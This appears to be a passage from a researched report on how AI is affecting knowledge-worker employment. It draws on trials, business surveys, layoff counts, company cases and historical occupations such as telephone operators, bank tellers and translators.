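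Of these experiments, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) came closest to replacing a colleague with AI. In the experiment, 2,234 people made advertisements, some with another person and others with an AI agent. Those working with AI each made 50% more ads than those working with another person, with better text but worse images. One person with an AI therefore made about three-quarters as many ads as two people together. An employer who needed the same number of ads would have needed fewer people, but more than half as many.

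These agents all predate the models of late 2026, and no published randomized trial appears to have tested those models in ordinary office work. *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a trial now under way, may do so. According to its registry entry, employees of a large consulting firm build and train their own AI agents from July 2026 to July 2027.

### Work beyond one's training

A German trial gives some support to Autor and Thompson's argument that AI can open skilled work to people with less training. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, gave AI to a random selection of 673 final-year IT apprentices. AI raised their performance on tasks beyond their formal training by 26–31 percentage points.

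Specialists still have an advantage in some trials. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave ChatGPT to a random group of 573 consultants for data-science tasks outside their field. The consultants did better than a control group but not as well as data scientists, and afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. In a separate trial by Anthropic, developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without it. The support staff in the GPT-3 study, however, kept some of their gains during outages. This may be because they saw good answers to the same kinds of question all day and could copy them, while the consultants and developers needed to understand something new.

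### From hours saved to positions lost

Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and spend 40% of that time on tasks that AI speeds up. If AI saves 15% of the time on those tasks, the team saves 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of its hours, which is 24 hours a week, or 0.6 of a position. Six percent is probably high for a typical office so far, since the ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) reviews surveys in which workers report saving a few percent of their hours.

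The team could use the 24 hours in several ways:

- It could produce more, as Microsoft's engineers did, if somebody wants the extra output.
- It could do the same work better, for example by spending longer on difficult clients.
- It could work less hard. Copilot users spent less time on email outside working hours, which is good for them and invisible in a firm's accounts.
- It could lose the time again to checking, as software teams did when agents sent them more code to review.
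- It could hire one person fewer.

It is difficult for a team this small to hire one fewer person, because each person who leaves was doing 40 hours of work a week and the others have only 24 hours to spare. In a department of 100, the same rate of time saving would cover the work of six positions. At the normal rate of departures in the model by Korinek and colleagues, about seven people would leave within a year, so the department could cut six positions without dismissing anyone by replacing only one of those who left.

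None of the randomized trials above reports what happened to staffing, pay or contracted hours among the workers who used the AI. Trials that assign AI to individuals are badly suited to measuring these effects. If a firm hires fewer people because half of a team works faster, the whole team shrinks, and comparing the two halves doesn't reveal the change. Only the staggered studies provide some evidence, on quitting in customer support and on employment in Chen and Stratton's firms.

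Chen and Stratton's result is evidence against large job cuts, but their study would not detect a saving as small as the one in the example. A 6% fall in the number of engineers is well within the range they could not rule out. If engineers made up 30% of a firm's staff, that fall would reduce total employment by 1.8%, which is also within that range.

For most knowledge workers to lose their jobs, AI would have to save much more time than the assistants did. To free five of the ten positions at constant output, it would have to save about 63% of the time on 80% of the team's work. Even the 55.8% saving from the early web-server task, if it held across 80% of the team's work, would free only 4.5 positions. Savings of that size across a whole job probably require AI that works without a person, as in the interview trial, and the published trials have tested such AI on only a few kinds of task.

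### What a trial inside a firm leaves out

Some features of the trials make AI look more useful than it would be elsewhere. The firms in the Copilot trial wanted to be early users, and researchers often pick tasks that suit the tool. Several of the trials also come from companies that sell the AI they tested.

Other features of these trials tend to make them understate AI's effects. Most lasted between a few weeks and six months and added a tool to jobs that otherwise stayed the same. *Mapping AI into Production* suggests that firms gain more once they look for ways to reorganize. Its 515 startups all got access to leading models and technical training, and a randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had rebuilt their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for it. Since every firm had the tools, the difference came from knowing where to apply them, which large firms with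 settled routines may take years to learn.

A trial at one firm also misses how changes in its prices affect jobs at its competitors. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to halve its fees. It may win enough clients to hire more staff, while a rival loses those clients and lays off 20 people. A trial at the first firm would record only faster accountants and perhaps some hiring, because the 20 people at the rival would be in neither of its groups.

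## How much companies use AI, and what it has done to their headcount

AI would put most knowledge workers out of work only if companies across the economy used it for a large part of what they do and then employed fewer people. In mid-2026 most American companies did not use AI, and many of those that did used it for only a few purposes. Some have hired fewer people because of it, but few seem to have dismissed staff whose work AI took over.

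### From firms that use AI to hours that it saves

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms used AI, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, a technology news site, reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Figures from before November 2025 are lower, partly because the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in production and now asks about any business function. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading the whole increase as growth in AI use.

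Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, and about that share were. This makes the forecast from early 2026 somewhat more credible, when 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. That would be slow growth, given that AI's abilities improve every few months.

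These percentages count a two-person bakery and a national bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, corrects for size. It found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where many knowledge workers work, 50% to 60% used AI. In April, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a note comparing this survey with two others that produced much higher numbers.

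| What the surveys measured | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 18% |
| Workers employed by those firms | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 32% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | Nov. 2025 | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI themselves | Nov. 2025 | 41% |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
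| Work hours that generative AI saves | Early 2026 | 2.2% |

The gap between 32% and 78% is too large to be sampling error. Much of it probably comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as AI, since the same executives gave only 54% when asked about generative AI. The worker survey found that 41% of workers use generative AI at work, which is more than the 32% who work at firms that report using any AI. Unless the surveys differ for some other reason, many people use chatbots at companies that tell the Census Bureau they don't use AI.

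Counts of firms that use AI can miss some users, but they greatly exaggerate how much work AI does. A company with 500 employees counts as a user if one person in marketing drafts posts with a chatbot. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds the same pattern among workers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share reaches half for less than 3% of tasks.

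Hours are a better measure of how much work is involved. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers every quarter and ask those who used generative AI in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. They publish the results as a running series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, the savings rose from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026, or from 39 minutes to 52 in a 40-hour week.

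Over a slightly longer period, from late 2024 to mid-2026, the share of work hours that people spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of work hours it saved rose from 1.4% to 2.2%. Nearly all of the growth in time saved came from people using AI more. An hour with AI saved about 20 minutes at both ends of the period, although the models improved a lot in between. One possible reason is that most people still gave AI the same kinds of small task, on which a better model saves little extra time.

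These estimates depend on workers judging their own time correctly, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged theirs badly. Surveys also disagree. HumanProgress, a website that tracks long-run trends, quotes a European survey in which 52% of workers used AI on the job in 2026, up from 26% two years before, and the median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. If every user saved that much, they would save 4% of all workers' hours, almost twice the American figure. Europeans are unlikely to be that far ahead, so much of the difference must come from how the researchers chose and questioned people.

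The American figures are still high compared with the starting point of the model by Korinek and colleagues, in which AI did or helped with 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. The two numbers should not match exactly, because an hour spent using a chatbot includes a lot of the worker's own reading and typing. But if Americans use AI for 6.3% of working hours, the model may well start too low. Even if knowledge workers accounted for all of those hours, though, they would be using AI for about a tenth of their working time, far below the 78% needed to halve their employment under the model's extreme assumptions.

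### How much of the work people hand over

Workers can direct AI or leave it to finish the job, and hours of use don't show which they did. The main evidence on this comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic uses software to sort a sample of conversations by how the user and Claude divided the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input, or just sends the result back for changes, such as making an email more casual. It counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, developing a piece of work with Claude or asking for feedback.

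In September 2025, Anthropic found that about half of chat conversations with Claude were automation. The share was 77% for businesses using the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. The difference is unsurprising, because companies usually connect a model to their software to have it complete tasks rather than discuss them.

Chat has since shifted slightly toward augmentation, which made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) also reported slightly more augmentation in API traffic for February. But people were also moving to other products, and if the users who delegate most leave chat for Claude Code, the automated share of chat can fall while automation as a whole grows. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, where an agent can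 work for hours. For blog posts, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human request. About two-thirds of the difference between the products in how much Claude decided for itself came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work.

Korinek and colleagues treat automated use as work in which no worker takes part. This overstates automation in chat, where someone has to type the request and will usually read the answer.

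The logs of one AI company have other limits. They record the request and the answer, but not how long an employee then spent correcting the answer, or any work that nobody gave to Claude. They also include personal chats, which made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly half on weekends. Claude's users are not typical workers, either. Anthropic linked a survey of roughly 9,700 users to their usage in spring 2026, and about 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of Americans.

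The logs are more useful for comparing kinds of work. Claude wrote about a third more per turn in conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations than in those about the tasks of poorly paid ones, but users also took about 50% more turns. So AI was not pushing people out of the more valuable work, at least in chat. In the survey, users were fairly calm about their own jobs. One in ten thought they were likely to lose theirs within a year, and 38% of those expected AI to be the reason, or about 4% of all respondents. They worried much more about their juniors, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job.

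### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October and 6% from a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They blamed it for 142,393 cuts from January to November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, and for 214,218 since 2023, when Challenger began counting AI separately.

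The cuts blamed on AI in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month, a small number in a country with 102 million knowledge workers. At the normal rate in the model by Korinek and colleagues, more than 600,000 knowledge workers leave their jobs every month. Some of the cuts also affect other kinds of workers. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, and many of those people presumably work in factories and warehouses.

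The count also varies a lot from month to month. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, so employers can have blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts in October. The technology did not change that much in a month. Challenger counts planned cuts when employers announce them, so a few large companies can sharply raise a month's total with cuts that will take years to carry out. In November, those announcing cuts included consumer goods companies and insurers, whereas earlier most had been technology companies. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes an executive at Challenger who thinks this shift is the real change. If it lasts, it will be better evidence than the monthly total that AI is spreading through the economy.

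Announced job cuts for all reasons fell by 41% compared with the first eleven months of 2025. The published percentages imply that the total dropped from about 1.15 million to 680,000, while cuts blamed on AI rose from about 55,000 to 142,000. Cuts for all other reasons therefore fell by about half. Some employers may have begun to describe ordinary cuts as AI cuts, but ordinary cuts may also have fallen for other reasons.

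Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Investors and journalists keep asking executives how AI will make their companies more efficient. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, observes that a chief executive "can more proudly blame AI" for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, says some companies appear to be cutting staff to free up money for AI. Such a company can honestly say that AI was the reason, even if AI does none of the dismissed workers' jobs.

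Companies seem to credit AI for layoffs when talking to shareholders but not when reporting to the government. New York requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff and to indicate whether technology is a cause. In a personal blog post, kcalhoon writes that none of 160 companies that had filed since March 2025, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, ticked the box. This doesn't prove that AI played no part. A lawyer would probably advise leaving the box empty in doubtful cases, since ticking it brings attention and no benefit. Because of this inconsistency, both the shareholder statements and the filings are weak evidence of whether AI caused the layoffs.

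A layoff announcement is more convincing if the employer says which work AI has taken over. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), both Challenger and Lightcast, a company that analyzes labor market data, say that employers' plans must name this work. Outsiders could check a statement such as "Our software now settles 60% of windshield claims", while "We are becoming an AI-first company" could accompany almost any cut.

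### What happened at three companies

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the usual example of a firm that went too far in replacing people with AI. In 2023, it set out to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig" for testing how much human work AI could replace. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reports that Klarna began hiring more people for customer support again in May 2025 because customers wanted the option of talking to a person. A company can let AI answer most customers and still need some staff for those who insist on a person or are already angry, the group that Alibaba's supervisors also found hardest, so the reversal does not mean that AI had failed at the work. Klarna's experience is also a weak guide to what the models of late 2026 can do, because it reversed course with the AI of early 2025.

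Block, the American payments company, went much further when it laid off about 40% of its staff in February 2026. CFi.CN lists it with Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that cited AI for large cuts that year. No published trial has found AI saving anything like 40% of a whole company's work, so Block was either acting on what it expected AI to be able to do soon or cutting staff partly for another reason, such as having grown too fast. The trials do not cover the newest agents, so that expectation could still prove right. It will take a year or more to see how many people Block hires back and whether its products suffer, which would settle the question.

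Anthropic has automated heavily while adding staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculated that by August 2026 AI agents working under employees' direct instructions put in six hours for every hour employees worked. The company has tripled in size over the past year. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), engineers submitted five times as much code per person as six months earlier, and code written by agents was about as likely to survive its first 90 days as code people wrote by hand.

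Since early 2025, the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical staff has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all its technical staff from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company still hires more technical staff than before. If the technical staff tripled along with the company, Anthropic now employs twice as many juniors as it did. For a graduate looking for a first job, the number of openings matters more than the percentage. But few companies triple in size in a year, and at one that isn't growing, the same fall in the junior share of technical staff would remove a third of its junior jobs.

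The company's staff now limit how much its agents can do. In sessions with an employee, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for instructions or approval. Even outside the technical departments, reading everything Claude wrote would have taken employees half their working week. Employees responded by building dashboards, writing standing instructions and having agents check each other. This work grew from about 10% of their sessions with Claude in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It is the kind of new task that Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework predicts, although existing employees did it.

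Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Such a company would like investors to believe that its product makes workers several times as productive. A more basic objection is that Anthropic's sales have grown with the AI boom, and an insurance company with the same tools and a steady number of customers would have had no reason to triple its staff.

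SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that bought AI for business use grew by 10% over the following two years, with the firms that spent the most per employee accounting for the growth. Growing companies have more money to spend on new software, so the result may reflect which firms buy AI more than what AI does to employment. In Chen and Stratton's study of coding tools, which followed firms before and after they adopted them, employment hardly changed. Neither result looks like the beginning of mass displacement, but neither study covers much of the period since agents became able to work for hours by themselves.

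### People who were never hired

Layoff counts don't include jobs that disappear because companies don't replace people who leave. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI mainly in this form, as companies merge roles and avoid hiring for jobs with many tasks that AI can automate.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is the most detailed account, based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, from startups to century-old manufacturers. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), two-thirds of the companies had hired fewer people because of AI, nine had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and only two had abolished jobs and laid off the people in them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so two-thirds is not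 an estimate for the economy. Paying customers of an AI company are also much more likely than most firms to have found a use for AI.

When managers say they hired less because of AI, their explanation has the same weakness as the stated reasons for layoffs. A manager whose budget was frozen may prefer to say the reason was efficiency. At Anthropic, about a third of the managers of machine learning teams, and a fifth of those managing software engineers, said in April 2026 that AI had led them to hire fewer people. The company was growing quickly at the time, so a position that one team did without may have gone to another.

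Even an honest answer can be hard to interpret. One startup told Anthropic's interviewers that it would need four times as many employees without AI. If it has 25 people, AI seems to have reduced employment by 75 jobs. But with four times the payroll, the startup would have needed much more money from investors and higher prices, and it might not have survived or even started. If it would not have existed without AI, then AI created its 25 jobs. The figure also leaves out the startup's competitors, who may have lost customers to it and cut their own staff.

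Employees have little reason to tell their employers how much time AI saves them. One executive in the interviews discovered that staff were hiding a saving of ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Of the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly helped employees and only 1% gave them more time off. As long as workers can keep such savings to themselves, companies will cut fewer positions than the technology would allow. This protection for jobs weakens as managers learn what AI can do, and some managers in the study were already using AI to produce reports on each employee's workload and errors.

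Outside contractors have the least protection, especially those abroad. A company that uses AI to answer its support calls can end a call center's contract in a few weeks, without severance pay or bad publicity. If the call center was in another country, the lost jobs don't appear in the company's headcount or in American employment statistics.

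## Occupations in which machines took over much of the work

Company records since ChatGPT's release cover only a few years and do not track people after they leave the company. The history of an occupation can cover a century, and in one case economists have traced what happened to individual workers. Machines have taken over the central task of several office occupations, with very different results. Most telephone operators' jobs disappeared, the number of accountants multiplied, and the number of bank tellers fell only after a generation.

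### Telephone operators

In 1920, an American who wanted to call a neighbor usually asked an operator, who joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women, and about 4% of the working women in that group had the job. With the dial telephone, each turn of the dial moved switches at the exchange until the circuit was complete, so local calls no longer needed an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the network, still needed operators for long-distance calls and emergencies, but expected to need up to 80% fewer of them in large cities.

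AT&T's regional companies converted to dial telephones one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once. The lost jobs were only about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, but as many as 40% of operators left each year, so the telephone company had been hiring constantly. As a result, the switch may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of the women in the age groups that had relied on it most.

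The women who already had the job fared worst. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked about 27,000 operators, including those who changed their names when they married, by matching census records with genealogists' online family trees. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the rate elsewhere. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who did have a job worked in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of former operators in other cities. A government survey published in 1933 reported on 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked elsewhere, and the other 27, about a third, apparently had no work.

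Women who came of working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, more often as typists and secretaries and sometimes as waitresses. Wage records are thin, but they show no sign that these women were paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross think that other employers found uses for workers who had become easier to hire, since most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Dial switching saved too little money for cheaper telephone calls to explain the new jobs.

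The slow pace of automation helped this recovery. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why AT&T took nearly a century to automate with technology from the 1880s. The early machines were no better or cheaper than operators, and converting an exchange took two to three years of preparation, including new telephones and new numbers for everyone. Only 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last ones got them in 1978.

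### Bank tellers

Cash machines look like the opposite case, at least until about 2010. Econlife (2015) reproduces figures from the economist James Bessen showing that the number of machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. One of Bessen's two explanations, according to Conversable Economist (2015), is that each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Lawmakers also contributed to this growth by relaxing limits on where banks could open branches. Total US employment grew by about a quarter over the same years, so tellers were already becoming a smaller share of the workforce.

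Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, argued that technology was moving workers to new jobs instead of replacing them entirely, but the number of tellers was already falling by then. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job postings by almost two-thirds. The technology responsible was mostly online and mobile banking. The Richmond Fed found in cell phone data that branch visits fell steeply between 2019 and 2021, and banks then closed many branches.

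The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 tellers in 2025, with median pay of $43,030, and projects another 13% decline in employment by 2035. The bureau also expects banks to hire about 26,800 tellers a year to replace people who leave. On these projections, banks would replace about six of every seven tellers who leave, so the occupation can keep shrinking without layoffs.

People often tell only the first half of the story of bank tellers to show that automation creates jobs, or only the second half to show that it destroys them. The two halves involve different technologies. The cash machine took over one part of a visit to the bank and left tellers with the rest, such as opening accounts and sorting out problems, which is why their jobs held up for 25 years. Banking apps then removed the reason for the visit, so cheaper branches no longer helped tellers. Someone who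 looked at the data in 2005 would reasonably have concluded that tellers were safe, and would have been wrong within about five years.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

The first electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, came out in 1979 and could do in minutes calculations that had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants clearly grew afterwards, because companies that could get a forecast in an afternoon asked for many more forecasts. In 2015, the American radio program Planet Money counted 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, repeats an estimate by the accounting professor Eldar Maksymov that the number quadrupled over 40 years. That is probably an exaggeration, since adding 600,000 would be a quadrupling only if there had been 200,000 accountants in 1980, and there were far more.

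Planet Money also counted 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks, which fits Autor and Thompson's finding that accounting clerks became scarcer and better paid. In 2025 there were still 1.53 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, with median pay of $50,670. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.6% fewer by 2035 in *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The growth in accounting did little to help clerks who lost their jobs, because accountants usually need a college degree.

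### Freelancers and translators

New technology affects freelancers early because clients can stop hiring them from one month to the next. After ChatGPT came out, writers on the freelance marketplace Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, according to a study cited in *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). Freelancers who made images lost more after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The economist Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% compared with posts for work that relies on manual skills. This effect is probably much bigger because a fall in posts also hurts people who have yet to win their first contract, and they do not appear in the records of working freelancers.

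Both studies measured the effects of early models. AI's score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has since risen sharply, so the losses have probably grown. Imteyaz and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20. Many were learning new skills just to win their next contract, and had trouble proving to clients what they had learned with AI. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that even people who retrain may find it harder to get their next job.

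Machines have done more of the work in translation, and for longer, than in any other occupation. Software now often produces a first draft, which a translator corrects. Slator, a trade publication, reports a government count of 78,300 US translators and interpreters in 2023. The Maryland Office of the Deaf and Hard of Hearing gives a count of 75,300 for 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* page gives 73,900 for 2025.

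That is a decline of less than 6% in two years, which seems mild for work that AI does so well, and nearly all of it was among freelancers. The self-employed share of these workers fell from 32% in 2023 to 28% in 2025, which works out to a drop from about 25,000 people to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. The government's median pay of $60,170 excludes the self-employed, so it would not reflect a collapse in their rates.

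The totals also combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language in courts, hospitals and schools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 2% growth by 2035, partly because video calls create work for sign language interpreters and partly because it thinks computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. The second reason looks doubtful for ordinary business documents in 2026. The number of translators could fall substantially while interpreters keep the total steady.

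### Call centers

About 2.67 million Americans worked as customer service representatives in 2025, with median pay of $44,770. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* lists them among the occupations for which the bureau expects limited demand. The bureau projects 141,800 fewer by 2035, a fall of 5.3%, or about half a percent a year. That would be remarkably slow if AI could already do most of the work.

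How much customer service work AI does varies widely between companies. Alibaba's agent could take on only a small share of chats in 2024, while Fortune (2025) reported Klarna's claim that its chatbot did the work of 700 full-time employees. Companies have also been moving customers to websites and apps for decades, and moving calls abroad, so AI is only one reason for American call centers to shrink.

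Much of the work that moved abroad went to India and the Philippines. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which also does accounting and software work, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, more than the year before, according to its trade association. AI agents that can hold a phone conversation were not yet common then, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026. Call centers in both countries are outside contractors, so clients can easily drop them. The centers' main protection is low wages, which leave clients less to save by switching to AI.

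### Programmers and software developers

American statistics separate software developers, who work out what a program should do and design it, from computer programmers, who turn the design into code. The two jobs overlap in practice but have fared very differently.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Projected change over ten years | −6% | +10% |
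| Median pay, 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |

The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* and *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* pages. In early 2025, Fortune reported that the number of programmers was at its lowest since 1980 and linked the fall to ChatGPT. But most of the decline happened long before language models could write code. In another government series, FRED's *Employed full time*, the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Some of the work went abroad, and some went to people whose employers call them developers.

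Developers are the better test of what AI does to skilled office work, because AI does a larger share of their tasks than of almost anyone else's. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, put their number at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. (His count is broader than the one in the table.) TPRI, the research group that published his paper, explains in *Why hasn’t AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026) that each developer produces more software than before, but total output has grown even faster. The same thing happened with tellers in the 1990s, and it is hard to know whether developer jobs will keep growing or start to fall, as teller jobs eventually did. App use did not grow in the study by Demirer and colleagues, and companies may not keep paying for software that nobody uses.

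*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found that employment in coding occupations was still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto ruled out the possibility that this was because coders work in industries that slowed down. According to The Decoder, the gap between actual and expected employment opened only in mid-2024 and is widest at contract IT firms, which employ around 40% of US programmers. The data do not show whether companies held back on hiring because AI was already saving them work or because they expected it to.

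By October 2026 demand was recovering, though not for beginners. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, and a 20% fall in employment among young developers. Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose 2.0% for developers and testers together and 1.7% for programmers, compared with 3.0% for all workers. One year of medians is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that AI is making these workers' skills more valuable.

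### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training positions and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

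Hinton was much more wrong about jobs than about AI, which can now read many kinds of scan well. In a study Mousa cites, reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to work such as talking to other doctors and overseeing scans. If AI halved the reading time, it would free 18% of their hours, which hospitals can easily fill as the population ages and doctors order more scans. Legal and insurance rules also keep doctors signing reports even where the software would be accurate enough. Radiologists' high pay partly reflects the years it takes to train them, so a shortage is not proof that AI has increased demand.

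### What decided the outcome

| Occupation | What the machine took over | What happened to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | The whole local call | Young operators down 50–80% in cities that switched |
| Tellers after cash machines | Handling cash | Up 5%, 1985–2002 |
| Tellers after mobile banking | The visit to the bank | Down nearly 30% since 2010 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Arithmetic and filing | Down about a third in 40 years, with higher pay |
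| Translators and interpreters | First drafts of written translations | Down 6%, 2023–25, nearly all self-employed |
| Software developers | Much of the writing of code | Still rising, but more slowly |
| Radiologists | Part of the reading of images | Still in short supply |

Falling prices increased demand, which clearly helped accountants, tellers and developers. But growing demand helps workers only while the extra business still needs people. Americans made far more telephone calls after 1920 than before, but the extra local calls on dial lines created no work for operators. The most important question about an occupation is therefore whether AI leaves some work that customers need and only people can do. So far it clearly does for radiologists, but it may no longer do so for freelancers who write short articles to order.

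The speed of automation mattered mainly relative to how quickly people left the job anyway. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so a telephone company that stopped hiring could lose most of its operators in two or three years. The people harmed were the older women who had meant to stay. Knowledge workers with ten years in a profession are more like those women than like the 18-year-olds who became typists instead of operators.

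It also mattered whether a similar job was growing nearby. A woman who could have worked a switchboard could learn to type within months, and offices wanted typists. But a bookkeeping clerk needed several years of study to become an accountant.

### When many office jobs change at once

Feigenbaum and Gross point out that telephone operators made up about as large a share of women's employment as cashiers or customer service workers do of all employment today. The operators' history would be a fairly good guide if AI replaced only call center workers, but AI can also do much of the work of general office clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks. Together with customer service representatives, these occupations employ 8.7 million Americans, about 5% of all workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to lose about 500,000 jobs by 2035. If they shrank as much as operators did, by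 around 65%, they would lose 5.6 million.

Office workers displaced by AI would also have fewer other jobs to move into. The generation of women after the switchboard operators became typists and secretaries. Only 40,400 Americans still worked as word processors and typists in 2025, and the government expects a third of those jobs to disappear by 2035, along with 114,100 secretarial jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment recovered least in factory towns, which had fewer offices to hire them, and during the Great Depression, when few employers were hiring. A recession while AI was spreading through offices could also weaken the recovery.

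Comparing cities that switched to dial telephones with cities that had not probably makes the national picture look better than it was, because it measures only the difference between them. If dial telephones reduced hiring everywhere, or if displaced women moved to other cities and competed for jobs there, the comparison would not show it. The older operators did move away more often. With AI there may be no unaffected city to move to, because a new model becomes available to every office in the country on the same day.

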